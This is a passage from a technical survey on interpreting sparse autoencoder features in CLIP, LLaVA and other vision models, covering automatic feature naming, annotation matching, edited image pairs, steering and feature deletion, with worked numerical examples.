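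A dictionary trained on text doesn't fit image tokens perfectly, either. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) took SAEs from language models and continued training them on three models that also accept images, including a relative of LLaVA. Training on image tokens turned the features further from their original directions than training on text tokens did, so the researchers used only text tokens to look for what the models had learned from images.

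The most detailed figures come from *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, which studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its structured SAE first groups an image's patches into regions, using their positions and how much they attend to each other. Two extra penalties favor few features per region and few regions per feature. The second penalty squares a feature's total activation across regions. One feature with strength 1 in each of four regions therefore gets a penalty of 16, while four features that each have strength 1 in a single region get a total penalty of 4.

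Another model judged whether each feature's descriptions from pictures and from text agreed. In this table, a feature is multimodal if it received both descriptions, and the last two columns multiply the earlier figures:

| Layer | Multimodal, ordinary SAE | Multimodal, structured | Agreeing share of these, ordinary | Agreeing share of these, structured | Agreeing share of all described features, ordinary | Agreeing share of all described features, structured |
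|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 72.1% | 29.4% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 48.2% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 40.4% | 32.2% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 54.9% | 30.8% | 31.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% |

The paper emphasises that agreement among multimodal features rises at every layer. But the structured SAE has fewer multimodal features, so at three of the four layers a smaller share of all its features have two descriptions that agree. At layer 15, features described only from pictures rise from 27.2% to 58.1% of the total.

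The high multimodal rates are compatible with the split that Papadimitriou and colleagues found in CLIP. A feature with 99% of its activation on images would have a modality score of 0.99, but it could still fire on enough captions for a model to describe them. The judging model counted any agreement score above zero as a match, but about two thirds of the multimodal features still failed this lenient test.

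## Checking a feature's name against images

Researchers can check a name like "koala" against images in several ways, although only changing the feature itself can show whether the model uses it:

| What the name "koala" implies | Checks that test it |
|---|---|
| the top-activating images show koalas | naming the top images |
| weaker activations also show koalas | predicting activations from the name (in part); guessing a picture from its features (in part); matching features to annotations |
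| the feature fires on most koalas | generating pictures from the name (in part); matching features to annotations |
| it stays off for things that merely go with koalas | synthetic images that excite the feature (in part); pictures that differ in one attribute |
| the model uses the feature | changing the feature itself |

### Naming a feature with CLIP-Dissect

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers need a way to name them automatically. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, let CLIP choose each name from the 20,000 most common English words. The method works on a neuron or a feature of any image model:

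1. CLIP compares every picture in a large collection with every word.
2. The researchers record how active the unit is on each picture.
3. The unit gets the word that CLIP matches best with the pictures that activate it most.

The last step uses only the 100 top-activating images. If $p(t \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ for picture $i$, the word's score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} \log\bigl(1 + w_i\,(p(t \mid x_i) - 1)\bigr) - \log p(t)$$

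Here $p(t)$ measures how well the word fits the top images of units in general, so the second term lowers the scores of words that fit almost anything. The weight $w_i$ falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. These weights keep one odd picture from ruling out a word. If CLIP gives the word a probability of zero for an image, the score drops by 6.2 for the top image and 3.5 for the hundredth, but without the weights it would be minus infinity in both cases.

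CLIP-Dissect works well when the correct name is among its candidates. Each output unit of an ImageNet classifier detects one known category, and the method named 95% of these units correctly when given the 1,000 category names as candidates. It found the right breed for 46 of the 118 dog-breed units even when using a collection of pictures without any dogs. Units inside the network are harder to name. Two evaluators compared the names of 500 such units with each unit's top ten images, scoring a good match as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and a poor match as 0. The average score was 0.655.

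Some of the errors confuse things that often appear together in images, like koalas and eucalyptus. The method assigned the name "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes, and it missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds. When researchers use CLIP to name CLIP's own features, the names may also repeat CLIP's confusions between concepts.

The choice of judge also affects the scores. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues used the average CLIP-Dissect score to measure how interpretable an SAE's features are. The same SAE's score ranged from 0.154 to 0.220 depending on which of seven CLIP-like models did the matching. A modified SAE scored better than the original with all seven models, so such scores can still be useful for comparisons made with a single judge.

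### Labels from a multimodal model

A language model that accepts images can write a whole phrase instead of choosing a word. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* tested this approach on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and another vision-language model, InternVL3:

1. Score each picture by the feature's average activation over all its patches.
2. Take the five pictures with the highest scores.
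3. Mark where the feature is active, either by hiding all the other patches or by laying a heatmap over the picture.
4. Show the five pictures to the model and ask what concept the feature represents.

Averaging over patches in the first step favours widespread responses over strong ones on a few patches. In a picture with 256 patches, an activation of 10 on five patches gives an average of about 0.2, while an activation of 1 on half the patches gives 0.5. A watermark or a distant ball could therefore activate a feature very strongly without the picture ranking in the top five.

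The labels also tend to name the wrong part of the picture. One feature was labeled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but when the researchers activated it on a blank picture and prompted the model to describe the picture, the output described a dense cluster of branches. They call this contextual bias, and counted cases of it among 300 features on which the two methods disagreed most. With heatmaps, 125 of the 300 features in InternVL3 got an animal's name although the blank-picture method described a background, compared with 19 when the inactive patches were hidden. The rate in a whole dictionary is probably lower, since the researchers picked these features for their disagreement, but the drop is a strong argument for hiding the inactive patches.

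Qin and colleagues named Sparse CLIP's features using only words, so the images that activate a feature most strongly provide an independent check on its name. This works only for features that respond to both images and text.

### What the top images leave out

Even a good label describes only the images that the labeller saw. Oikarinen and Weng checked lower-ranked images for some of their most interpretable units. The names fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% and top 5% often showed things only slightly related to the name. In these lower-ranked samples, names for colours fitted better than names for objects.

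Part of this is unavoidable for neurons. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures, 50 for each category, so the top 0.1% is 50 pictures, the same as the number of koala pictures. Even if a neuron ranked every koala first, the pictures after the top 0.1% would have to show something else. An SAE feature can avoid this problem by being zero on all other pictures, which is why its weak activations are worth checking.

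Two later papers suggest that these weaker activations matter to the network. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect and don't reliably predict what causes the lower ones. According to *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), the best description of a unit changes with the range of activations, and networks use several ranges when making decisions. Both papers studied neurons. SAE features may well be more consistent, but a label based on five images wouldn't show whether they are.

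### Predicting activations from a name

If a name is right, someone who knows only the name should be able to predict where the feature fires. Chiaburu and colleagues based their word-based score on this idea. They divided each picture into a grid of 16 squares and had LLaVA describe the texture, shapes and colours in each one. Given the descriptions and activations for five of the feature's top images, a Gemma language model wrote an explanation, then used it to predict the activation of each square in five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

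Shuffling the descriptions lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depended on what the pictures showed. Across 27 combinations of SAE, image encoder and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, so most of the variation in activations remained unexplained.

To check the score, 16 people did the same task for two features, "branches" and "water". The language model did better than the average person on both, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. The model's predictions tended to be accurate on the same images as people's, with a correlation of 0.62, but this estimate is based on 14 images and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

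This test goes beyond naming the top images, because it includes weakly activated squares and pictures on which the feature should be off. It still leaves out pictures with moderate activations, which aren't in the top ten and are unlikely to appear in a random sample of five. It also suits some concepts much better than others. A symmetry feature, for example, would probably fail even with the right name, because nobody could tell from descriptions of 16 separate squares that a whole picture is symmetric.

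Another way to check a feature's name is to generate new pictures from it. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* used an image generator to draw what each label described, then measured the feature's activation on those pictures. For Gemma 3, with labels from heatmaps, the generated picture activated the feature more than a random ImageNet picture 79% of the time. Because the pictures are new, this partly tests whether the feature fires on most instances of its concept.

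Generating pictures from a feature's label and checking whether the feature fires on them wouldn't expose contextual bias. A picture generated from "bird perched on a branch" contains a branch, so a branch feature would fire on it and the wrong label would score well. Labels from heatmaps did better on this test than labels from pictures with hidden patches, which scored 72%, even though heatmaps led to more animal names for background features. Generating pictures of birds in flight and of branches without birds would be a fairer test.

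### Synthetic images that excite a feature

Feature visualisation generates a picture that activates the feature strongly. It starts with random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the feature's activation. It then changes the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats this many times. Extra rules favour smooth, natural-looking pictures, since the result could otherwise look like static.

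A synthetic picture needs to contain only what raises a feature's activation, whereas photographs of tennis also contain courts and crowds. The picture for Fry's tennis feature contains the letters "ATP", which suggests that the feature responds to writing about tennis as well as to tennis equipment. A grid of photographs might not reveal this. Adding "ATP" to photographs unrelated to tennis would test whether the letters activate the feature.

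Synthetic images of what a unit responds to call for care. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that these images can be completely unrelated to how a network handles photographs. They gave an image classifier a small circuit that detected whether the input was a photograph or a synthetic image. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its synthetic image showed a doughnut, and they could also make the synthetic images show the Mona Lisa. Scrambling the synthetic images for the whole last layer lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

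Nobody has tampered with CLIP in this way, so the other experiment is more relevant. In unmodified networks, synthetic images activated largely different intermediate units than photographs did. A synthetic image may therefore activate a feature through units that photographs rarely activate.

Synthetic images don't seem to help people much. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), participants saw two altered versions of a photograph and had to say which one activated a CNN unit more. They did better with synthetic images made to activate the unit than with no reference images, but ordinary photographs that activate the unit helped about as much.

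The method is also hard to apply to a whole dictionary. Fry found that it took too much computing and depended too heavily on its settings, and published synthetic images for only four features: tennis, Border Terriers, mushrooms, and birds on branches.

### Guessing a picture from its features

Most papers show example features chosen by the researchers. Fry's web app included a game that avoids this selection. The player sees which features are active on a hidden picture, along with the top images for those features, and tries to guess what the picture shows. Because the picture determines which features appear, muddled features appear too.

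The game also tests weaker activations to some extent. Few pictures are among the top 16 for any feature, so most of the activations a player sees are below the maximum. If a koala feature often fired weakly on teddy bears, it would sometimes mislead the player.

Fry didn't report how often people guessed correctly, but a scored version would be easy to design. Players could choose the hidden picture from ten candidates, so that random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. If the candidates were chosen at random, one clear feature would often be enough. For example, if only one picture showed a koala, players could identify it from a koala feature even if the other 25 active features meant nothing. If all ten showed koalas, players would have to rely on features for pose, background or style. To test the feature names themselves, the game could show them without the images.

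### Matching features to human annotations

For some datasets, people have already labelled every picture, so researchers can check a feature's name without relying on a small sample. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two such datasets in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. CUB has photographs of 200 bird species, labelled for 312 attributes such as a striped belly or a cone-shaped bill, and COCO has everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. The team trained SAEs on class tokens from CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

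Their simplest method calculates the F1 score of every feature for every attribute, then matches each attribute to the feature with the highest score. Any activation above zero counts as firing, so a high score is evidence about the feature's top images, its weaker activations and how much of the concept it covers.

One feature may be too few if the dictionary has split a concept up. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match attributes to small groups of features, using a procedure called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP):

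1. Start with all the pictures that have the attribute.
2. Choose the feature whose firings match these pictures best.
3. Remove the pictures on which that feature fires, and choose the feature that best matches the rest.
4. Stop after three features, or earlier if a new feature doesn't raise the F1 score of the group.

The group fires if at least one of its features does, which is a logical OR. Adding a feature to the group can therefore fill gaps but can never remove a false positive. For this reason, the version that Klotz and colleagues recommend chooses features by a score that gives more weight to precision, with $\beta = 0.5$ in the formula

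$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Suppose 100 birds in a dataset have striped bellies, and three features respond to some of them. Feature C fires only on striped birds that feature A misses, plus a few others:

| Feature | Striped birds | Other birds | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

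Choosing by $F_1$ would start with B. Its 60 false positives would stay in the group, so the group's $F_1$ could never exceed 0.77. Choosing by $F_{0.5}$ starts with A and adds C, and the two together have an $F_1$ of 0.92.

In the real dictionaries, groups consistently matched the annotations better than single features did. Choosing features one after another to fill gaps was essential. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 features trained on COCO, a group of up to ten features chosen in this way had an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.16 for the ten features with the best individual scores. (Both figures are corrected for chance.)

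A logical OR is the right way to combine features when a concept has split into kinds, such as striped sparrows and striped woodpeckers. It also repairs absorption, because grouping a "dog" feature that stays off for corgis with a corgi feature covers the missing cases. But Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly represented by one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A group of those two would fire on every striped wing and every plain belly. Identifying a striped belly requires both features to be active at once, which the method can't express.

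Chance matches are also more likely in a larger dictionary, because each attribute is compared with more features. Even an untrained SAE, with random weights, matches the annotations better as it gets larger. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

### Pictures that differ in one attribute

A feature can match an annotation well by responding to something that appears alongside the labeled object. One of Klotz and colleagues' SAEs had a feature that matched COCO's label "sports ball". Its top four images were all related to tennis, but not all contained a visible ball. The best way to find out whether the feature responds to balls or to tennis is to remove the ball from an image and leave everything else in place.

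To do this on a large scale, they used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In synCUB, the model changes one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, while keeping the bird's pose and surroundings. In synCOCO, it removes one kind of object from a scene. They removed objects rather than adding them because added ones often looked out of place.

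Many of the edits failed. Only 2,534 of the 9,000 pairs generated for synCOCO made it into the dataset, all checked by people. synCUB kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs, but people checked only the ones that an automatic classifier flagged. In a later blind check, they rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged pairs, so roughly one pair in ten may still be faulty.

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched features respond to an edit in the right direction. For each attribute, one counts how often its group of features switches on, subtracts how often it switches off, and divides by the number of pairs. This gives $\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ for the attribute that the edit adds and $\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$ for the one it removes. Then

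$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\mathrm{add}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

For example, suppose 100 edits change a solid belly to a striped one:

| Matched features | Switch on | Switch off | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "striped" (added) | 60 | 5 | 0.55 |
| "solid" (removed) | 5 | 50 | −0.45 |

The TAPAScore is 0.55 − (−0.45) = 1.00. The maximum is 2, reached when every edit switches the "striped" features on and the "solid" features off. The synCOCO edits only remove things, so the maximum there is 1, and scores on the two datasets aren't comparable. The score also ignores partial changes. If removing a ball lowered a feature's activation from 5 to 0.1, this would count as no change.

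Klotz and colleagues also checked the features matched to attributes that an edit didn't target, because a high score would mean less if edits switched features indiscriminately. These features switched in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. The researchers describe these rates as low, but 21% is substantial, even if faulty edits explain some of it.

Editing an object out of an image is the best image-based test of whether a feature stays off for things that merely accompany its concept. If the "sports ball" feature tracks tennis instead, it should stay active when the ball is removed but the racket and court remain. Klotz and colleagues describe a feature's response to an edit as causal alignment. The edits show what makes the feature fire, but not how it affects later parts of the model.

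### Trained, untrained and random

A useful measure of interpretability should give a trained SAE a better score than an untrained one. Klotz and colleagues compared several measures on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. The match with annotations was clearly lower for the untrained SAE and the random activations, and the TAPAScore was almost zero.

The three had nearly the same average MonoSemanticity score (MS) on both datasets. Benson and colleagues' results with random feature directions are consistent with this. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on another measure, which tests how well the whole dictionary preserves which pictures are neighbours.

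In defence of MS, it is meant to score single features, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, and an average can hide differences between them. Suppose all 1,000 features of an untrained SAE have an MS of 0.12, while a trained SAE has 950 such features and 50 excellent ones with an MS of 0.9. The averages are almost the same, at 0.12 and 0.16, although only the trained SAE has useful features. CUB also makes the task harder, because all its pictures show birds, so even random pairs are fairly similar.

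This defence only partly works, because Pach and colleagues propose averaging MS over a layer to assess how clear its features are overall. The result is good evidence against judging a whole dictionary by its average MS, but not against using MS to find the clearest features within a dictionary, which is closer to what their user study tested.

MS is averaged over features and the match score over attributes, so a dictionary with a good feature for each of COCO's 80 objects and 4,000 meaningless features would have an excellent match score but a poor average MS.

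### Larger dictionaries

Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits. The details depended on the type of SAE. These are the results for CLIP when matching uses groups of features (JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each feature):

| SAE | Match with bird attributes | Response to bird edits | Response to object removal |
|---|---|---|---|
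| TopK | best at 2,048 features | best in small dictionaries, then falls sharply | falls in the largest dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | best at 512 | follows the match | falls in the largest dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | best at 256 | follows the match | best at 2,048, but lower overall |
| JumpReLU | best at 4,096 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

The gap was widest for TopK on the bird pictures. On COCO, the match improved with size for every type and levelled off around 512 to 1,024 features. For DINOv2, most declines were milder, and the Matryoshka SAE responded best to bird edits at the largest sizes.

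A good match also did not reliably predict how features would respond when an object was edited out of an image. Across all the CLIP dictionaries, the two scores rose together on the bird pictures. But on COCO, the correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features. Perhaps objects in everyday scenes are easier to detect from their surroundings, which the edits leave in place.

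Klotz and colleagues conclude that too large a dictionary makes features less interpretable, and recommend moderate sizes. But their "large" dictionary has 4,096 features, about four times the width of CLIP's class token, while Fry's dictionary was 64 times as wide. CUB also has only about 12,000 pictures. As the dictionaries grew, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs got worse at reconstructing CUB pictures that they hadn't been trained on, which suggests overfitting. With millions of training pictures, the best size might be much larger.

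Features in a larger dictionary could also be clear but too specific for the annotations. If the dictionary has a separate feature for each of 20 breeds, a group of three features can't cover "dog", and removing a dog of another breed would not affect the group. However, allowing more than three features per group hardly improved the match, which is evidence against this explanation.

### Probes and missing annotations

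Klotz and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each attribute on the original activations. On the bird attributes, the probes matched the annotations much better than any SAE's features did. CLIP's activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs captured only part of it in a form that a few features could express. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probes learned from the labels and could use every number in the activation. Still, a probe is the better choice for someone who only wants to detect striped bellies and has labels for them.

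Faulty annotations can also lower match scores. For "striped breast", at least one of the top images was clearly striped but lacked the label. For "orange upperparts", three of the four top images showed birds that were orange on the underside, so the features seemed to track the colour but not its position. For "purple underparts", none of the four top images showed a bird with them, probably because so few birds in the dataset have them.

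The more basic limit is that annotations cover only concepts that someone thought to list. CUB's list has belly patterns and bill shapes, and COCO's has giraffes and umbrellas, but neither includes Italy, the 1950s or symmetry. A feature could detect one of these perfectly and still match no annotation. The match score is an average over the listed attributes, so neither such a feature nor one that fires at random would affect it.

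## Changing a feature and observing the effect

To find out how a feature affects a model's output, researchers keep the picture the same, change the feature's activation by hand, and run the rest of the model. Choosing a new value for the activation is called steering, and setting it to zero deletes the feature. Editing the picture instead, for example by removing a ball, can show that the feature responds to balls, but not what it does to the output.

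A feature that fires on every koala picture and no others may still have no effect on the model's output. Suppose only the koalas in a dataset have thick grey fur, and CLIP's later layers use a koala direction to match captions but ignore a separate direction for fur. A fur feature would fire on exactly the koala pictures, but deleting it would not change any caption's score.

For a small change, the effect on an output $F$, such as a caption's score, is approximately

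$$\Delta F \approx \delta\,(g \cdot w_k)$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the feature's activation and $w_k$ is its direction. The gradient $g$ is the rate at which $F$ changes with each number in the activation. If the koala direction is (1, 0), the fur direction is (0, 1) and $g$ is (3, 0), one extra unit of "koala" raises the caption's score by 3 and one extra unit of "fur" does nothing. How well the feature correlates with koalas appears nowhere in the formula. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes this point about language models, where a feature with a stronger correlation need not have a larger effect. For large changes the formula itself can fail, because the gradient changes along the way.

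### Encode, change, decode

Stevens and colleagues describe the procedure in six steps:

1. Encode a token's activation $x$ into feature activations $z$, and decode them into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Calculate the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Replace one feature's activation, $z_k$, with a new value, $z'_k$.
4. Decode the changed list of activations.
5. Add the error $e$ back.
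6. Run the rest of the model and compare its output with the original output.

With the error restored, the edited activation is

$$x' = x + (z'_k - z_k)\,w_k$$

so nothing changes except this feature's contribution. Take the picture of a telephone and a parrot with the activation (1.2, 1.6, 1), and suppose an imperfect SAE reconstructs it as (1.2, 1.6, 0.8). Deleting the telephone feature and decoding gives (0, 0, 0.8). Adding back the error gives (0, 0, 1), which is the parrot at full strength. Without step 5, the edit would also have weakened the parrot by a fifth.

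Some methods skip step 5. For these methods, a fair comparison is between the edited and unedited reconstructions, because both contain the same error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the unedited reconstruction as the baseline for a language model.

Steering also cannot show which inputs make a feature fire. The encoder determines that, but steering overrides the encoder by setting the activation by hand, and the edit uses only the feature's direction in the decoder. If a koala feature also fires on teddy bears, steering it could still make the model describe koalas every time.

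Steering also doesn't show what made the feature fire. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that the patches where a CLIP feature is active are often not the ones that cause it to fire, because self-attention mixes information across the image. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth, but it also needed eyes and a nose.

### Turning edits into pictures

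In 2024, Gytis Daujotas used an image generator to make the effect of an edit visible. The SAE's input was the final 1,280-number vectors that a large CLIP model produced for 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. About 58,000 of the SAE's 163,840 features fired on at least one picture. The rest never fired, perhaps because the SAE needed more training.

Daujotas changed a feature, decoded the result, added back the SAE's reconstruction error and gave the edited vector to Kandinsky 2.2, which generates images from CLIP vectors. The SAE explained 88% of the variation in the vectors, but images generated without the error lost some visual quality.

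To compare features quickly, Daujotas applied each one to the same template picture. One of the resulting previews showed the subject being held, another showed it turning into an American robin, and another showed three of something. A human reviewer judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen previews clearly showed the intended change. Most of the features that hardly changed the template represented things like text or fine compression artefacts.

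Google's Gemini model then named the features from their top-activating images and previews. The reviewer rated 63% of 200 randomly chosen labels as good or great. The gap between 88% and 63% suggests that some clearly visible changes are hard to name.

The "three of something" preview is better evidence for a number feature than a grid of pictures containing three objects, because the edit changed how many things the generator drew. But it is one example, and nobody reported how often the feature produces exactly three objects or whether it works equally well for large and small ones. A score for random directions would also help, because some of those might produce clear changes too.

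The previews used 7.5 times the highest activation found in the data. Daujotas justified large values by arguing that a picture usually has many active features for similar things, so changing one slightly may do little. In a second study, with 81,920 features trained on 5 million web pictures, Daujotas therefore grouped features with similar directions and edited them together. Lowering activations in that study gradually thinned fog and shrank an animal until it disappeared.

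People can also use generated images to correct a wrong name. Daujotas had described a big cat in a demonstration as a tiger, but a reader pointed out that the generated versions were spotted or black and never striped, which fits a leopard.

### Making LLaVA see a pencil

Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5 through its image encoder. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on patch tokens from layer 22 of CLIP, with 64 times as many features as each token vector has dimensions. To steer the model, they set one feature to the same value on every patch token, decoded the tokens without adding back the SAE's reconstruction error, and passed them to the unchanged language model.

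In their best-known example, the researchers gave LLaVA a white image and the instruction "Write me a short love poem". Without steering, the poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. As they increased the activation of a pencil feature, the poem took on attributes of pencils, and eventually it was only about pencils.

Setting features to negative values could also suppress objects. For a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, lowering the knife feature made LLaVA first call the knives wooden utensils, then leave them out. LLaVA similarly called a laptop a computer monitor before omitting it. It still described the board, the strawberries and a nearby pencil holder correctly.

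To test more features, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA to name what was in the image in exactly one word, while setting one feature at a time to 100. They used CLIP to measure how similar the answer was to the feature's 16 top-activating images:

| Pictures and words compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures and random category names | 0.185 |
| top images and unsteered answers, white image | 0.212 |
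| top images and steered answers, white image | 0.259 |
| ImageNet pictures and their correct category names | 0.283 |

The white-image figures cover 1,000 features. Steering raised the average by 22% from its starting value of 0.212, although the paper describes this as a 22% gain within the range set by the reference values. The effect is more impressive when measured on that range, from 0.185 to 0.283, where the average rose from 28% to 76% of the way up.

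Any named object might match the top images better than a word for a blank picture does. A second experiment makes this unlikely, though it covered only ten features. It used 1,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the unsteered answers could name real objects. Those answers still scored only 0.211, and steering raised the score to 0.263.

Averages hide how often steering fails. For 100 features, Pach and colleagues compared it with a standard alternative, which takes the difference between average activations with and without a concept and uses this as the direction. Another language model judged the answers:

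| Outcome | SAE feature | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| added concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| answer still followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| unwanted concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| unrelated images still described correctly | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The SAE features changed the target about as well as the alternative did, and were much better at leaving everything else unchanged. However, about half of the attempts to add a concept failed to make it appear.

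Steering can also make a feature look broader than it is. Pach and colleagues found that steering with a golden retriever feature could produce answers about any kind of dog. They suggest that the language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the SAE does. Absorption is another possible cause. If the breed feature has absorbed the general dog direction, increasing its activation also adds "dog". Under either explanation, the feature could still fire only on golden retrievers.

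### Measuring steerability

Joseph and colleagues wanted to know how many features have a precise effect on CLIP. They compared each image with a vocabulary of 5,000 words and turned the similarities into probabilities. They then set one feature to a fixed strength on all patches and measured how the probabilities changed. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before steering and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ is the probability afterwards, the feature's steerability is

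$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{v}\left(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\right)^2$$

Squaring makes the score higher when steering concentrates probability on fewer words. If every word starts with a probability near zero and steering moves all the probability to one word, the score is close to 1. If steering spreads it evenly over ten words, each contributes 0.1², and the score is 0.1. Joseph and colleagues counted features that scored above 0.1 as steerable.

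In CLIP's deeper layers, usually 10–15% of neurons and features passed. In one SAE on layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested passed, and about 100 of those, including a dragon feature, moved nearly all the probability to one word. A tree feature raised the probability of words for trees. A feature named "apache" raised the probability of words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue", which suggests that "apache" here means the helicopter.

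A sample of a quarter of the SAE's features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the layer's neurons reached about 50. The SAE's advantage here comes from its size, because the samples contained 12,288 features and only 192 neurons. That is roughly 4 words per 100 features and 26 per 100 neurons.

A feature with a low score may still have an effect. Joseph and colleagues suggest that it might work only together with other features, or that the vocabulary might lack the right word. One feature, for example, raised "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" without favoring any one of them. A feature can also score high without having a single meaning, because one that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would get the same score as one that promotes two words for trees. The score also doesn't account for the images that normally activate the feature, so it would not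 show that a dragon feature fires mostly on lizards.

### Editing feathers and sand

Stevens and colleagues made a more specific kind of prediction. They trained a linear classifier to recognise 200 bird species from CLIP's class token, selected patches showing a bird's distinctive markings, and looked for SAE features active there. If a feature represents blue feathers, suppressing it should turn a blue jay into a similar bird that isn't blue. These were their results:

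| Original prediction | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| blue jay | blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| tropical kingbird | yellow feathers | gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| purple finch | red feathers | field sparrow |

Each new species lacks the suppressed marking but resembles the old one in other ways. This pattern is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which almost any damage could cause. But damage could also push a prediction towards the most similar species, which for a blue jay might be Clark's nutcracker anyway. Suppressing the crest instead of the colour would be a good comparison. If the prediction still became Clark's nutcracker, the original result would be weak evidence that the suppressed feature represents blue feathers.

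A similar experiment used DINOv2 and a classifier that labels each patch of a scene. Suppressing a sand feature on every patch changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. Suppressing a bed feature produced the label "pillow" where there were pillows and "table" for the bedspread. Suppressing a car feature removed a van from the labels as well, so "car" may be too narrow a name for that feature.

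Stevens and colleagues found these features by hand and don't report how often such edits fail. They also added their own classifiers, so the edits show that the features carry information a classifier can use, but not that CLIP uses that information to match captions.

### Which features affect classification

Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE, their SAE for patch and class tokens, to test how features affect CLIP's classification of ImageNet pictures. Deleting a category's most active features lowered accuracy far more than deleting random ones. They also tried keeping only the category's most active features and deleting all the others.

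CLIP's original accuracy was 68.25%. Replacing its activations with the SAE's full reconstruction lowered it to 64.82%, and deleting every feature lowered it to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. Accuracy rose as the researchers kept more of a category's top features.

They also deleted the features that were most often active across the whole dataset. This made little difference until they had deleted many of them. A feature can therefore be active on many pictures but contribute little to telling them apart.

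The results from keeping only selected features need some caution, because the researchers chose those features using each picture's correct category. Keeping only the features typical of beagles also removes many that would point to other breeds, so the selection itself favours the correct answer.

A second experiment shows most directly that the same features can be active while their effect on the output changes. Lim and colleagues compared ordinary CLIP with a version adapted to particular tasks by MaPLe, a method that adds a few learned tokens and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. On half of the categories in a flower dataset, the adaptation raised accuracy from 56% to 88%, even though mostly the same features were active before and after. The adapted model classified some pictures correctly from the same set of features that had led CLIP to the wrong answer.

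Joseph and colleagues deleted features to remove misleading cues. In photographs of celebrities, CLIP classifies gender partly by whether the hair is blond. Deleting features that were more active on blond people raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1% without lowering overall accuracy, while random deletions at the same layers had almost no effect. For bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, the gain was smaller under the same rule, from 22.4% to only 24.6%. Deleting 495 features that responded to printed words, about 1% of the dictionary, raised accuracy on one set of typographic attacks from 54% to 79% but lowered it on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points.

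These deletions are good evidence about what CLIP normally does, because they remove activity that was already there. But they usually remove groups of features, so they can't confirm that any single feature is named correctly.

### Normal use or an extreme direction

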